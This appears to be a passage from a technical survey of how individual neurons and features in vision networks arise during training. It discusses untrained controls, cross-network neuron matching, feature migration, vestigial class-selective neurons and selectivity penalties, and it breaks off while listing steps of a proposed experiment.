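Untrained networks also have units selective for objects other than faces. In one comparison, Baek and colleagues found 465 units selective for faces, 772 for horns, 107 for flowers, 63 for chairs and 7 for hands. They also tested the 1,000 ImageNet classes and found selective units for 39. Classes whose pictures formed tighter groups in the layer's activations tended to have more of these units (correlation 0.59). A random network preserves some of the differences between pictures, so a class with a simple, consistent layout can stand out without any learning.

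Baek and colleagues then trained networks on three sets of pictures. Training on ImageNet with added faces made the face-selective units more selective and improved face detection, but left fewer of these units than before training. Training on a version of ImageNet with few faces made the units less selective and worsened face detection. Someone who counted only face-selective units would have concluded that training with faces had harmed face detection.

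### What an untrained control must match

An untrained control is fair only if researchers search the trained and untrained networks in the same way. They need to examine the same number of neurons in each, use the same pictures, concepts and selection rule, and put the same effort into describing the neurons. They also need to test several sets of random weights, because results vary between them. The number of face-selective units had a standard deviation of 63 across Baek and colleagues' untrained networks, so a single network could easily have had 190 or 310.

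The selection rule must also suit both networks. A rule such as "activation above 5" selects nothing in a random network whose activations never exceed 1. Network Dissection avoids this problem by setting a separate threshold for each neuron. Class selectivity also depends on how often a neuron is active. A neuron that is active on a single picture has a class selectivity of 1, whatever the picture shows. If training makes neurons active less often, their average selectivity can rise even if none of them has become a better detector.

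Another possible control is to shuffle a network's weights, which keeps their values and changes only their arrangement. *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks* (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2020) also reports face-selective units in an AlexNet with shuffled weights. If the weights come from a trained network, this control tests whether selectivity depends on their arrangement or whether their values alone would produce it.

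### Pairing neurons from two networks

A detector that appears in many separately trained networks is unlikely to be an accident of one run. To look for such detectors, researchers have to pair neurons by their responses, because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. They run the same images through both networks and compute the correlation between each neuron u in one and each neuron v in the other:

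r(u, v) = average of [(u − μ_u)/σ_u] · [(v − μ_v)/σ_v]

The average is taken over all images and positions, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a neuron's activation. Two neurons whose activations rise and fall in proportion have a correlation of 1, even if one neuron's activations are ten times as large.

The next step is to decide which correlations count as a match. Suppose network A has a curve neuron A1 and an unrelated neuron A2, while network B has two near-copies of the curve neuron:

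| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| A2 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

If each neuron in A is matched to its most correlated neuron in B, A1 and A2 both match B1. If each neuron must have a different partner and the total correlation is maximized, A1 matches B2 and A2 matches B1, because 0.85 + 0.30 is more than 0.90 + 0.20. If two neurons match only when each is the other's best match, the only pair is A1 and B1. B2 then appears unique to its network, although it responds much like A1.

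*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) paired neurons one to one across separately trained networks. It also used two looser methods, predicting a neuron in one network from a few neurons in the other and comparing whole groups of neurons. Convergence was partial. Networks learned some features reliably and others only sometimes, and groups of neurons often covered the same space even when the individual neurons differed. For example, one network might have curve detectors at 0, 36 and 72 degrees and another at 18, 54 and 90. No neuron would have an exact partner, but both groups would distinguish the same curves.

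This is compatible with Brown and colleagues' finding that networks from different starting points did not end up with matching neurons. Bau and colleagues found similar numbers of detectors in AlexNets that they had trained from different random weights, but that does not show that the networks had the same detectors.

### Units shared across tasks and designs

Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, looked for matches between networks that differed much more. They used three image generators and five recognition networks, including ResNets and vision transformers, which had been trained with class labels, with captions or on images alone. For each comparison, one generator made 1,600 pictures, and the researchers correlated its neurons' activation maps with those of the recognition networks on the same pictures. They kept a pair if each neuron was among the other's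 five best matches. A generator neuron counted as shared by all the networks only if it had a match in every recognition network.

After the researchers grouped near-duplicates, about 50 shared concepts typically remained. Some were objects or parts, such as a hand or a fish, and others were contours, shading or skin tone. The method needed no list of labels, so it could find concepts that Network Dissection would miss. The generator also helped the researchers interpret the matches. One shared neuron seemed to respond to a hat, but newly generated pictures that excited it showed that it responded to red.

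Neurons that correlate across networks do not always detect what their labels suggest. In one picture of a dog with its mouth closed, neurons in two networks responded where the tongue would normally be. They may have detected the usual surroundings of a tongue, a misleading association that both networks could learn from the same kind of photographs.

*Rosetta Neurons* shows that very different networks share some units, but 50 concepts are few compared with the thousands of neurons in these networks. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) measured how the number of shared neurons changes with network size. They compared only MLP neurons and used a stricter rule, counting two neurons as shared only if each was the other's single best match. For vision, they matched neurons in recognition networks with 80 million to 5 billion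 weights against neurons in newer image generators, using 50,000 generated pictures.

The number of matches grew more slowly than the number of neurons, roughly in proportion to the neuron count raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, going from 40,000 neurons to 600,000 multiplies the neurons by 15 but the matches by only about five, so the shared fraction falls to about a third of what it was.

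The study prints exact counts for pairs of language models that differ only in their random seed:

| Size of each model | Neurons | Matches before training | Matches after training | Share matched after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million weights | 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 97 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

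These shares are for language models under one strict rule, so they do not apply to vision networks, but they also decline with size.

### How much of the matching is chance

Mutual best matches exist even between unrelated networks, because the pair with the highest correlation always qualifies. If the correlations were independent random numbers, about half of all neurons would have a mutual partner. Real neurons within a network resemble one another, so many can have the same best match in the other network, which lowers the number of mutual matches. Researchers therefore have to measure the chance level instead of calculating it.

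Dravid and colleagues used two controls to test the matches between networks. In the first, untrained networks had few matches, and the number did not grow steadily with network size. In the second, they shuffled the positions in one trained network's activations, so that the correlations compared responses to different inputs. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained. Most of the matches between trained networks therefore depend on shared responses to the same inputs.

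The choice of pictures had a modest effect. In a comparison of OpenCLIP and DINOv2, generated pictures gave about 93 percent as many matches as real photographs, and the two sets of matches had an intersection over union of about 0.8. When neurons only had to be among each other's several best matches, there were more pairs, but their number grew with size at nearly the same rate. The growth rate is therefore more robust than any particular percentage.

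The number of matches with the generators rose steadily with model size for DINOv2 but not for DINOv3. DINOv3's training encourages some intermediate activations to keep statistics from earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how features are arranged among neurons. The number of shared neurons may therefore depend on the training method as well as on the pictures.

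### Why most neurons have no partner

Dravid and colleagues explain the falling share with a model of superposition. They rank features by importance and assume that the importance of feature r is proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1. Let s_r measure how cleanly a single neuron isolates feature r, and let N be the number of neurons. The network then maximises

the sum of w_r · log(1 + s_r), with the sum of s_r at most κN

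where w_r is the feature's importance and κ is a constant. Because of the logarithm, separating a badly mixed feature helps more than purifying one that is already clean. The best solution is

s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features up to rank r₀, and 0 for the rest

The cut-off r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β). With β = 2, a network needs four times as many neurons to isolate twice as many features. Isolated features produce matching neurons in different networks, while the remaining neurons carry mixtures that differ between networks.

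The model also predicts that as networks grow, shared neurons become more specific to one feature and the others respond to a greater mix of features. To test this in OpenCLIP, Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most strongly activated each neuron and asked whether the neuron responded to one visual feature. The proportion of "yes" answers rose with network size for matched neurons and fell for unmatched ones. They also had GPT-5.4 predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron, and it was right 79 percent of the time. This was an easy test because half of the images were among the neuron's strongest and the other half came from the weaker half of its range.

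The results count against the view that nearly all neurons in large vision transformers have a single clear meaning. They support superposition less strongly, because the model is built on the assumption that a network represents more features than it has neurons. The study also did not measure β, and any growth rate below 1 would fit some value of β.

A neuron can lack a partner without being a mixture. It may be one of several copies, like B2, or belong to a family that another network divides at different angles. Two networks might also divide cars into different but equally sensible types. The share of neurons with partners is therefore a lower bound on what the networks have in common, if researchers subtract the matches expected by chance.

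### High-low frequency detectors and the mouse

Some evidence for universality comes from comparing descriptions of neurons instead of correlating their activations. The best example after curve detectors is high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. Olah and colleagues found them in AlexNet, VGG and ResNet networks as well as in InceptionV1. The researchers had not predicted these neurons, so wishful thinking is a less likely explanation than it would be for a detector they had set out to find.

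Ding, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, described similar cells in mice. They recorded neurons' responses to natural images and trained a network to predict them. They then used the network to synthesise varied images that should all strongly excite a chosen neuron, and confirmed in living mice that they did. For some neurons, the receptive field (the region of the image that affects the neuron) had two parts. One part responded to a texture wherever its stripes or spots fell, while the other needed a fixed pattern. In natural images that strongly excited these neurons, the border between the two parts tended to follow object boundaries where fine detail met coarser detail.

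The resemblance is striking because gradient descent did not shape the mouse's brain. This suggests that a difference in detail is a useful sign of an object's edge for any system that sees natural scenes. But the mouse cells don't exactly match the artificial neurons, because one part of their receptive field responds to a specific pattern. Researchers could make a closer comparison by showing the same images to mice and to InceptionV1, correlating the responses, and checking whether high-low frequency detectors match these cells better than other neurons in the same layer.

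### When detectors appear

To see when detectors appear during training, Bau and colleagues applied Network Dissection to checkpoints of an AlexNet trained on scenes. In the fifth layer, object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each, or roughly one pass through the 2.4 million training images. They found no sign that neurons in this layer became texture or material detectors before becoming object detectors.

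When a neuron first counts as a detector depends on the cut-off for its overlap score. Suppose the scores of 50 neurons all rise steadily from 0.030 to 0.050 during training. With Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04, the number of detectors jumps from 0 to 50 between two checkpoints, although nothing in the network changed suddenly. With a cut-off of 0.045, the jump would come later. Plotting the scores, or repeating the count with several cut-offs, would show the steady rise.

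The number of matches between networks can also fall unexpectedly during training. In Dravid and colleagues' language models with 160 million and 410 million weights, the number of matches peaked at 5,192 and 9,770 at the first checkpoint after the start, then fell to the 3,156 and 5,178 shown above. Zimmermann and colleagues' interpretability score for ResNet-50 also peaked early. They suggest that complex features replace simple ones, which could also explain the fall in matches if simple features differ less between networks. Comparing only untrained and finished models would have missed the peak.

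### Following features through layers and epochs

Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, followed features through both training and depth. They trained a small vision transformer with 12 layers on ImageNet for 300 epochs, reaching an accuracy of 72.6 percent. At each checkpoint they studied, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 960 features on every layer, using only the extra vector from which the network predicts the class. Each feature could then serve as a reference:

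1. Record how strongly the reference feature is active on each of 50,000 test images.
2. Apply the same autoencoder to the network's activations at another layer or epoch, and correlate the feature's activations there with the original ones.
3. Take the separate autoencoder trained at that layer and epoch, and find the feature whose activations correlate best with the original ones.
4. Use the higher of the two correlations as the similarity score.

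In symbols, if z_k is the reference feature's list of activations, z_k′ the list from step 2, and y_j the list for feature j of the other autoencoder, then

similarity = max[ρ(z_k, z_k′), max over j of ρ(z_k, y_j)]

Here ρ is Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of the activations and ignores their size. The first term can miss a feature that is still present but now points in a different direction, and the second can miss one that the new autoencoder failed to find. Taking the higher value reduces both errors but gives unrelated features more chances to look similar.

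The scores for each reference feature form a grid of layers and epochs. Järve and colleagues ignored scores below half the highest score in the grid, not counting the reference point itself. They then found the feature's centre at each epoch by averaging the numbers of the remaining layers, weighted by score. A feature counted as migrating if its centre moved by more than one layer between the start and end of its active period. It counted as stable if the centre moved by less than half a layer and the feature spent at least 70 percent of its weighted active time within one layer of its main location. Features that spread over many layers formed a separate group.

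### Where the features moved

Most migration happened early in training, and more of it was towards earlier layers than deeper ones. No more than about 4 percent of features migrated deeper at any reference point. Where migration was strongest, the average centre moved about 2.5 layers towards the input. More features became stable in deeper layers, and they did so sooner. Features in early layers often lasted a long time but were less tied to one layer, while those found in middle and deep layers early in training tended to disappear quickly.

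One interpretation is that the network first computes some features in its later layers and then learns to compute them in earlier ones. The transformer also adds each layer's output to a running total, which can carry a feature from an early layer into many later ones. This could explain why early features lasted so long and spread across layers.

Features also became more specific. Järve and colleagues examined features from four points in training and found that the share responding mainly to one ImageNet class rose from 8 percent at epoch 1 to 33 percent at epoch 300. They connect this with evidence from Network Dissection that networks learn low-level features earlier. They found no clear relation between how specific a feature was and how it moved.

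The broad pattern was similar on a dataset with ten general classes, though there it was mainly features from later layers that moved towards earlier ones. The experiments used one small network design and did not repeat training with different random seeds. They also omitted the vectors for individual patches, so they may have missed features that matter only in one part of a picture.

### How a threshold can move a feature

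The definition of migration can turn a small change in similarity into a large movement. Suppose a feature has only two notable similarity scores at each epoch, one in layer 3 and one in layer 8, and the highest score outside the reference point is 0.60. The rule then ignores everything below 0.30:

| | Score in layer 3 | Score in layer 8 | Centre with a threshold of 0.30 | Centre with a threshold of 0.25 |
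|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.28 | 0.60 | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| End | 0.32 | 0.60 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Only one score changed, by 0.04, but under the study's rule the feature moves about two layers towards the input. With a slightly lower threshold, it barely moves.

A threshold relative to the highest score also lets at least one point in the grid pass whenever a feature has some positive similarity elsewhere, however weak. A feature whose best match is 0.10 therefore gets a history, just like one whose best match is 0.90. An absolute minimum would remove weak histories, but a minimum of 0.50, for example, could also make a real feature seem to vanish when its correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.49.

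These examples do not show that the migration in the study is an artefact. Random threshold crossings would need some additional cause to favour earlier layers so strongly. Repeating the analysis with several thresholds would show how much of the movement remains. A shuffled control like that of Dravid and colleagues would show how high similarity scores get by chance. Training several autoencoders on the same checkpoint would show how much of the apparent change comes from the autoencoders.

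### One neuron, several features

Tracking a neuron by its number across training checkpoints avoids the matching problem, but the neuron's function can change completely. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) observed this in a version of CLIP whose final layer they had expanded to 55,296 outputs and given a ReLU. For any one input, most outputs were zero, and many of the others had a recognisable meaning. Because the model processes both images and text, the researchers could name an output by finding which of 98,619 words activated it most. They did this at 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 percent of training.

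Output 40397 began as a feature for beards. In the middle of training, it responded most to the actor Ryan Gosling, and by the end it detected the footballer David Beckham. When it switched to Beckham, another output became the Gosling feature. A researcher who followed output 40397 would report that the network had replaced Gosling with Beckham. One who looked for the best match to the Gosling feature at each checkpoint would report that it had moved to another neuron. Both would be correct, because the first method tracks how training changed one set of weights and the second checks whether the network still has the feature.

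Other changes were more gradual. One output first responded to red fruits and various animals, then to rose hips, and finally to both rose hips and dog roses. Another went from sports pictures to football and then to Lionel Messi. A third began with British-style houses and later covered British money, food and cities. Some outputs therefore became narrower, while others became broader.

Qin and colleagues chose these histories as examples and did not measure how common such changes are. The histories also rely on the words and images that excite an output most, which can make a change look more abrupt than it was. If an output's response to Gosling rises from 4 to 6 while its response to beards stays at 5, the top label switches from "beard" to "Gosling". Five checkpoints are too few to tell whether one feature gave way to another gradually or all at once. Recording the output's response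 to a fixed set of pictures of beards, Gosling and Beckham at many checkpoints would show which happened.

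## Whether neurons can explain what training did

Checkpoints can show when a detector appeared, but not why. It is tempting to infer the reason from the finished network. If it has a neuron for wheels, then training must have produced that neuron because detecting wheels lowers the error. This explanation depends on four claims:

- The neuron detects wheels, and not something that merely accompanies them.
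- Training on this task produced the detector. It did not come from the random starting weights or from earlier training on another task.
- Detecting wheels lowers the error.
- That is why the detector formed. If wheels had been useless for the task, the neuron would not have come to detect them.

Researchers can use drawings and edited photographs to test what a neuron detects, and compare it with neurons in untrained networks to see whether training made a difference. They can use ablation to test whether the trained network relies on the neuron. But none of these methods can establish why the detector formed, because that depends on what would have happened in a different training run.

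*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for testing so many places at once. The paper recommends testing every explanation of a network against explicit alternatives. For a wheel neuron, one alternative is that it helped early in training but no longer does, and another is that it is a side effect of learning something else.

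### Penalising selectivity throughout training

Ablation removes a neuron from a network whose other weights developed alongside it. It therefore cannot show whether the network needed to learn such a neuron in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, addressed this by changing what training rewards. They added a term to the loss:

loss = −Σ y_c · log ŷ_c − α · μ_SI

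The sum is the usual classification loss, where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_c is the probability that the network gives to class c. μ_SI is the average class selectivity index, taken first within each layer and then across layers so that wide layers do not dominate. It excludes the output layer, which has to be selective. If α is negative, selective neurons raise the loss, so training makes neurons less selective, and a positive α does the opposite.

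They trained 20 networks with different random seeds for each setting. These are the results for a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet:

| α | Average selectivity | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.12 | about the same as with α = 0 |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| 5 | above 0.35 | about 25% |

Ordinary training thus produced more selectivity than was best for accuracy. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity did not improve accuracy, but a 2.5-fold reduction did not lower it either, and a 20-fold reduction lowered it by only about 2 percent. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested, even at the smallest setting.

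The penalty might only move class information from single neurons into combinations of them. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted combination of neurons with the highest selectivity. Averaged over the layers, this maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not simply moved into combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed. Some combinations there still favoured one class, even though the single neurons had become less selective.

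The index can also fall without any loss of information. The neuron that averages 6 on ski resorts and 2 on other scenes has an index of 0.5. If the network adds 8 to the neuron's output on every picture, the averages become 14 and 10 and the index drops to 4/24, or 0.17. The next layer can subtract the 8, so the rest of the network is unaffected. Leavitt and Morcos found that a second measure of selectivity fell too, and that the penalised networks differed from normal ones by more than shifts and rotations of their activations. The penalty therefore did more than add constants, but it is unclear how much of the index's fall came from them.

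These results show that a classifier can have class-selective neurons without needing them. They are weaker evidence about why training produced those neurons, because gradient descent responds to errors on the training images, whereas the table shows accuracy on test images. A neuron could form because it lowers the training error by helping the network memorise its training images, yet make the network less accurate on new ones.

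The penalty also targets selectivity for classes, not for features that several classes share, such as wheels or fur. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a network could do without neurons for parts and textures.

### Selective neurons in the first epochs

If networks can manage with much less class selectivity, something else must explain why they learn it. To look for an explanation, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) studied when selectivity appears during training. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, they measured the selectivity of every channel at every epoch while ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs. Selectivity rose sharply in all four of the network's successive groups of layers within the first few thousand batches of the first epoch. In the first three groups, it then fell over the next few epochs and settled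 at a lower level. It stayed high in the last group, which is closest to the class scores.

The researchers then switched off the neurons of one group after another at different points in training, starting with the most selective. In the first and third groups, this reduced accuracy more in early epochs than in later ones. The pattern was less clear in the second group. Switching off neurons in random order reduced accuracy by about the same amount throughout training.

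However, in all but the last group, removing random neurons did more damage at every epoch than removing the most selective ones. So the selective neurons in the earlier layers mattered more at the beginning of training than later, but they were never the neurons the network depended on most.

To find out whether the early peak matters for learning, Ranadive and colleagues used the penalty of Leavitt and Morcos at different times. They applied it to the first three groups, with α = −20:

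| When the penalty applied | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the start, and kept on | Clearly lower, with no recovery in 60 epochs |
| From any of epochs 1 to 5, and kept on | Little or none |
| For the first four epochs only | Lower at first, but recovered by epoch 20 |

The first two rows are good evidence that a network's history matters. After epoch 5, both kinds of network trained on the same pictures with the same loss, including the penalty, yet one remained worse. The difference must come from what they had learned before the penalty began. Someone who examined only the finished networks would find few selective neurons in the early layers of either, and could wrongly conclude that such neurons had played no part in the better one.

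The last row limits this conclusion. Networks that missed the early peak still reached normal accuracy once the penalty stopped, so the peak is not essential for that. The damage was permanent only when the penalty lasted throughout training.

The strength of the penalty probably accounts for much of the difference between these results and those of Leavitt and Morcos, who improved accuracy by penalising selectivity from the start of training. They got their best result with α = −1. Ranadive and colleagues found almost no harm at that strength, some at −5, and much more at −10 and −20.

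A strong penalty might disrupt early training for reasons unrelated to selectivity. With an average index of 0.3, a penalty at α = −20 adds 6 to the loss. That is about as large as the classification loss at the start, which is log 1,000, or 6.9, for a network that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes. Networks given the same penalty later were fine, but a network may be easier to disrupt before it has learned anything. Applying an equally strong penalty from the start to some property unrelated to classes would separate the two explanations. The smaller ResNet18 and ResNet34 give another reason for caution, because only their last two groups of layers had an early rise in selectivity, but penalising the first three groups from the start still reduced accuracy.

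### How a neuron becomes a remnant

Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the selective neurons begin as shortcuts. In the first few epochs, the activations of early and late layers were very similar, a sign that the network was passing on little more than a weighted sum of its input. A ResNet's residual connections can also carry class information from an early layer to the end almost unchanged. At that stage of training, a neuron in an early layer that favours one class can therefore contribute almost directly to the class score.

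Suppose an early neuron responds to large areas of green, and the later layers, still untrained, provide no better cue for recognising golf balls. Training strengthens the neuron because doing so lowers the error. A few epochs later, deeper neurons recognise the ball's dimpled surface, and the green neuron adds little. The error no longer depends much on it, so training does little either to preserve or to remove it. The finished network then contains a neuron that favours golf balls, although the conditions that led training to strengthen it no longer hold.

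The researchers describe the class-selective neurons in the early layers of fully trained networks as vestigial, the term evolutionary biologists use for a structure that has lost its original function. Their data fit this description but do not fully establish it, because they tracked averages over groups of layers, not single neurons. The neurons that are selective at epoch 90 might be the ones that were selective at epoch 1, or others that became selective later. Correlating each neuron's selectivity index at the two epochs would show which. A high correlation would support the vestigial description, while a correlation near zero would mean that the later selectivity has a separate origin.

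### The argument from training history

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, makes the general case for this kind of evidence in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). She criticises explanations based only on a network's final state, comparing them to stories about how the leopard got its spots, which give a trait a purpose without examining how it arose. A feature may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a by-product with no function. It may have needed another feature to develop first, as a complex eye needs simple light detection, or it may have crowded out a rival, as a keen sense of smell reduces the need for sharp vision.

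Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) uses class-selective neurons as an example. According to the article, a network performs better if researchers prevent it from developing these neurons, so they may be left over from early training and may even hold the network back. The example is a good one, but the improvement is less general than the article suggests. Performance improved in the ResNet18 with a moderate penalty on class selectivity, but not in the network trained on CIFAR-10, and a strong penalty from the beginning of training did harm.

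Saphra also explains why ablating a finished network is not enough. A neuron may interact strongly with many others, so switching it off can have a large effect that is mostly unrelated to its supposed function. Training history provides another test, because a structure responsible for an ability should appear when the ability does. She describes a language model that quickly improved at difficult grammar after one internal structure formed. Researchers can also compare training runs. If runs with a stronger structure also have more of the ability, and nothing else explains the correlation, the link is more credible than one observed in a single network.

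Timing alone can't prove a cause, though, since two things that appear together may both depend on a third. Saphra acknowledges that causal claims require interventions, and that some claims need no training history, such as the claim that a neuron is active when a certain property is present. She proposes only that researchers who analyse a finished network should repeat the analysis on several checkpoints.

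In an older example from vision, Zhou and colleagues followed single neurons of an AlexNet through training and found two that matched roads before one came to match cars and the other aeroplanes. If the car neuron was detecting roads early in training, its growth at that stage cannot have depended on how well it detected cars. The obvious explanation of the finished neuron, that detecting cars helps to recognise scenes, misses this early stage. The road detector may have been a useful starting point for detecting cars, because cars and roads appear in the same pictures.

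### Changing the task and the data

If detectors form because they lower the error, a different task should produce different detectors. Bau and colleagues tested this by applying Network Dissection to AlexNets trained on self-supervised tasks, which need no human labels. One network learned to put the shuffled pieces of a picture in order, another to add colour to grey pictures, and another to predict the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors compared with networks trained on labelled scenes. The network trained to predict sound did have some object detectors, perhaps because recognising people and cars helps to predict sound.

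The researchers proposed that units represent the concepts a task requires, but one of their examples does not support this well. The network that learned to colour pictures had almost no colour detectors, even though its task was all about colour. It received only grey pictures and so had no colour to detect, which means the missing detectors reflect the input rather than the usefulness of the concept.

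Later self-supervised methods also weaken the idea that object detectors depend on labels. *UniMoCo* (2021) applied Network Dissection to a training method that can use labels for all, some or none of its images. The version trained without labels had more detectors than an ordinary network trained with all of them. The number of different concepts detected showed no clear trend as the share of labeled images grew, and was highest at 10 percent. The shortage of object detectors found in 2017 probably resulted from the particular tasks used to train those networks.

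These comparisons give the inference some support because they show that the kind of training affects which detectors appear. But networks trained for different tasks are often trained on different pictures too, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. Zhou and colleagues trained another network to write captions for photographs, and it developed many object detectors. The captions mention objects, which could explain this, but so could the photographs. A cleaner comparison would keep the pictures and change only the labels. For example, two networks could be trained on the same street photographs, one to predict the type of vehicle and the other to predict whether it was day or night. If only the network that predicts vehicles developed a wheel neuron, the usefulness of wheels for its task would be a much better explanation than the photographs.

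Training settings can change the detectors even when the task, pictures and accuracy stay about the same. Adding batch normalization, which rescales each layer's activations, raised an AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0 to 50.5 percent but clearly reduced the number of detectors. Removing dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, lowered accuracy to 49.2 percent and left the network with more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Objects were equally useful for recognising scenes in all three cases, so their usefulness cannot explain the differences.

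### Detectors inherited from earlier training

Developers train many image networks on a general task and then adapt them to a narrower one. A detector in the final network may therefore have nothing to do with the narrower task.

Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued training it on scenes. In the fifth layer, 139 of the 256 neurons kept the same label. When they trained on scenes first and then ImageNet, 135 did. Most of the 117 neurons that changed in the move to scenes came to detect something similar to what they had detected before. The similarity was in shape for 47 neurons, texture for 31, colour for 18 and type of object for 13. Only 8 had no clear connection. Two dog neurons changed to horses and cows, and one neuron changed from white dogs to waterfalls. Waterfalls were worth detecting because of the new task, but the earlier training on ImageNet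 helps to explain why this particular neuron came to detect them.

Adaptation can also leave nearly all features unchanged. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied MaPLe, which adapts CLIP without changing its weights. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing the picture's vector with the vectors of the class names. MaPLe adds a few vectors to the inputs and early layers of both the image and text networks, and trains only those vectors.

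The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 49,152 features on a late layer of the original CLIP, then used it on both versions of the network. For each class, they compared the features that were most widely active before and after adaptation. They did this for 11 tasks, adapting the network on half of each task's classes and keeping the other half for testing. The counts below are averages per class, for the classes used in adaptation:

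| Task | Features active before and after | Before only | After only | Accuracy on adapted classes | Accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 69.9% → 73.8% | 67.2% → 68.2% |
| Flowers | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3% → 88.1% | 69.3% → 68.4% |
| Textures | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.1% → 75.2% | 53.4% → 55.6% |
| Satellite pictures | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.6% → 73.1% | 62.4% → 55.8% |

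Accuracy on the flower task rose by 32 points with almost no change in the most active features. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to the right classes. The last column supports this conclusion, because better perception of flowers in general should also have raised accuracy on the flowers left out of the adaptation, where it fell slightly. Satellite images were the main exception, probably because they differ most from what CLIP usually processes.

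The experiment's design probably favoured this result, because few new detectors could form while the weights were frozen. The autoencoder had also learned its features from the original CLIP, so it could not count any feature it had not learned there. Ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the weights, might produce more new features. Still, the flower result shows that finding a feature in a finished network is not enough to establish which training produced it. It would be wrong, for example, to credit the flower training with producing a petal feature found in the adapted network.

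### What a lower error leaves unexplained

If detecting wheels lowers a network's error, that may explain why the network represents wheels somewhere, but it does not explain why one neuron responds to wheels and little else. Rotating a layer's outputs can destroy most of its detectors without changing what the later layers are able to learn. The network's design also affects how interpretable its neurons are. Cammarata reports that his redesigned InceptionV1, trained on the same pictures as the original, has far more interpretable neurons in its last layer. His claim is about how readable the neurons are, not what the task requires, so the two networks may well represent many of the same things.

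The loss also measures the output of the whole network and not the quality of any one neuron. For an incoming weight w of a neuron with activation a, the slope that gradient descent uses is

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂a · ∂a/∂w

for one picture and one position. The first factor, ∂L/∂a, depends on every later weight and on what the other neurons already contribute. Suppose the score for "car" is the sum of a wheel neuron and a window neuron, the score should be 1 for a car, and the loss is half the squared error:

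L = ½(a_wheel + a_window − 1)²

The slope with respect to the wheel neuron is a_wheel + a_window − 1. If both neurons output 0 on a picture of a car, the slope is −1 and training strengthens the response to wheels. If the window neuron already outputs 1 and the wheel neuron outputs 0, the slope is 0 and training does not change the wheel neuron. Wheels are equally informative in both networks, but whether a wheel neuron forms depends on which detector came first, which may depend on the random starting weights.

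*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the term "circuit Darwinism" for the view that gradient descent selects useful circuits much as natural selection favours useful traits. Circuits may seem to explain training better than neurons do, since circuits produce scores. CarolusRenniusVitellius first accepted this view and hoped to add a precise definition of a circuit later, but now considers that definition the main problem, because the view makes very different predictions depending on what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment.

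The wheel neuron helps recognize both cars and bicycles, so training on pictures of bicycles strengthens it and also improves the recognition of cars. Whether that training selected part of the car circuit depends on how the circuit is defined. The circuit could include the wheel neuron, in which case training on bicycles selected part of it, or it could consist only of connections used solely for recognizing cars, in which case the wheel neuron belongs to the circuit's environment.

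CarolusRenniusVitellius proposes looking for parts that training strengthens and weakens together, and treating those as a unit. This would at least base a circuit's boundary on training rather than on a researcher's choice of behaviour. The author calls the proposal incomplete. It also has to account for parts that belong together only some of the time, like the green neuron that helps to recognise golf balls until deeper layers take over.

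### An experiment that could support the inference

A researcher who wants to show that training produced a wheel neuron because detecting wheels lowers the error has to intervene while the neuron is forming. Ranadive and colleagues come closest, but they suppressed a general property in many layers at once. The same approach could work for one detector:

1. State in advance how to measure wheel detection, including responses to weak and unusual examples, and which classes should suffer without it.
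2. Train a network and save frequent checkpoints. Find one from shortly before the neuron begins to detect wheels, and make several copies of it.
3. Continue training the copies on the same pictures in the same order, with one difference between them, as described below.
4. Compare the training error, the accuracy on each class, and the detectors that each copy develops.
5. Repeat everything with several sets of starting weights, finding the wheel neuron in each by its responses and not by its number.

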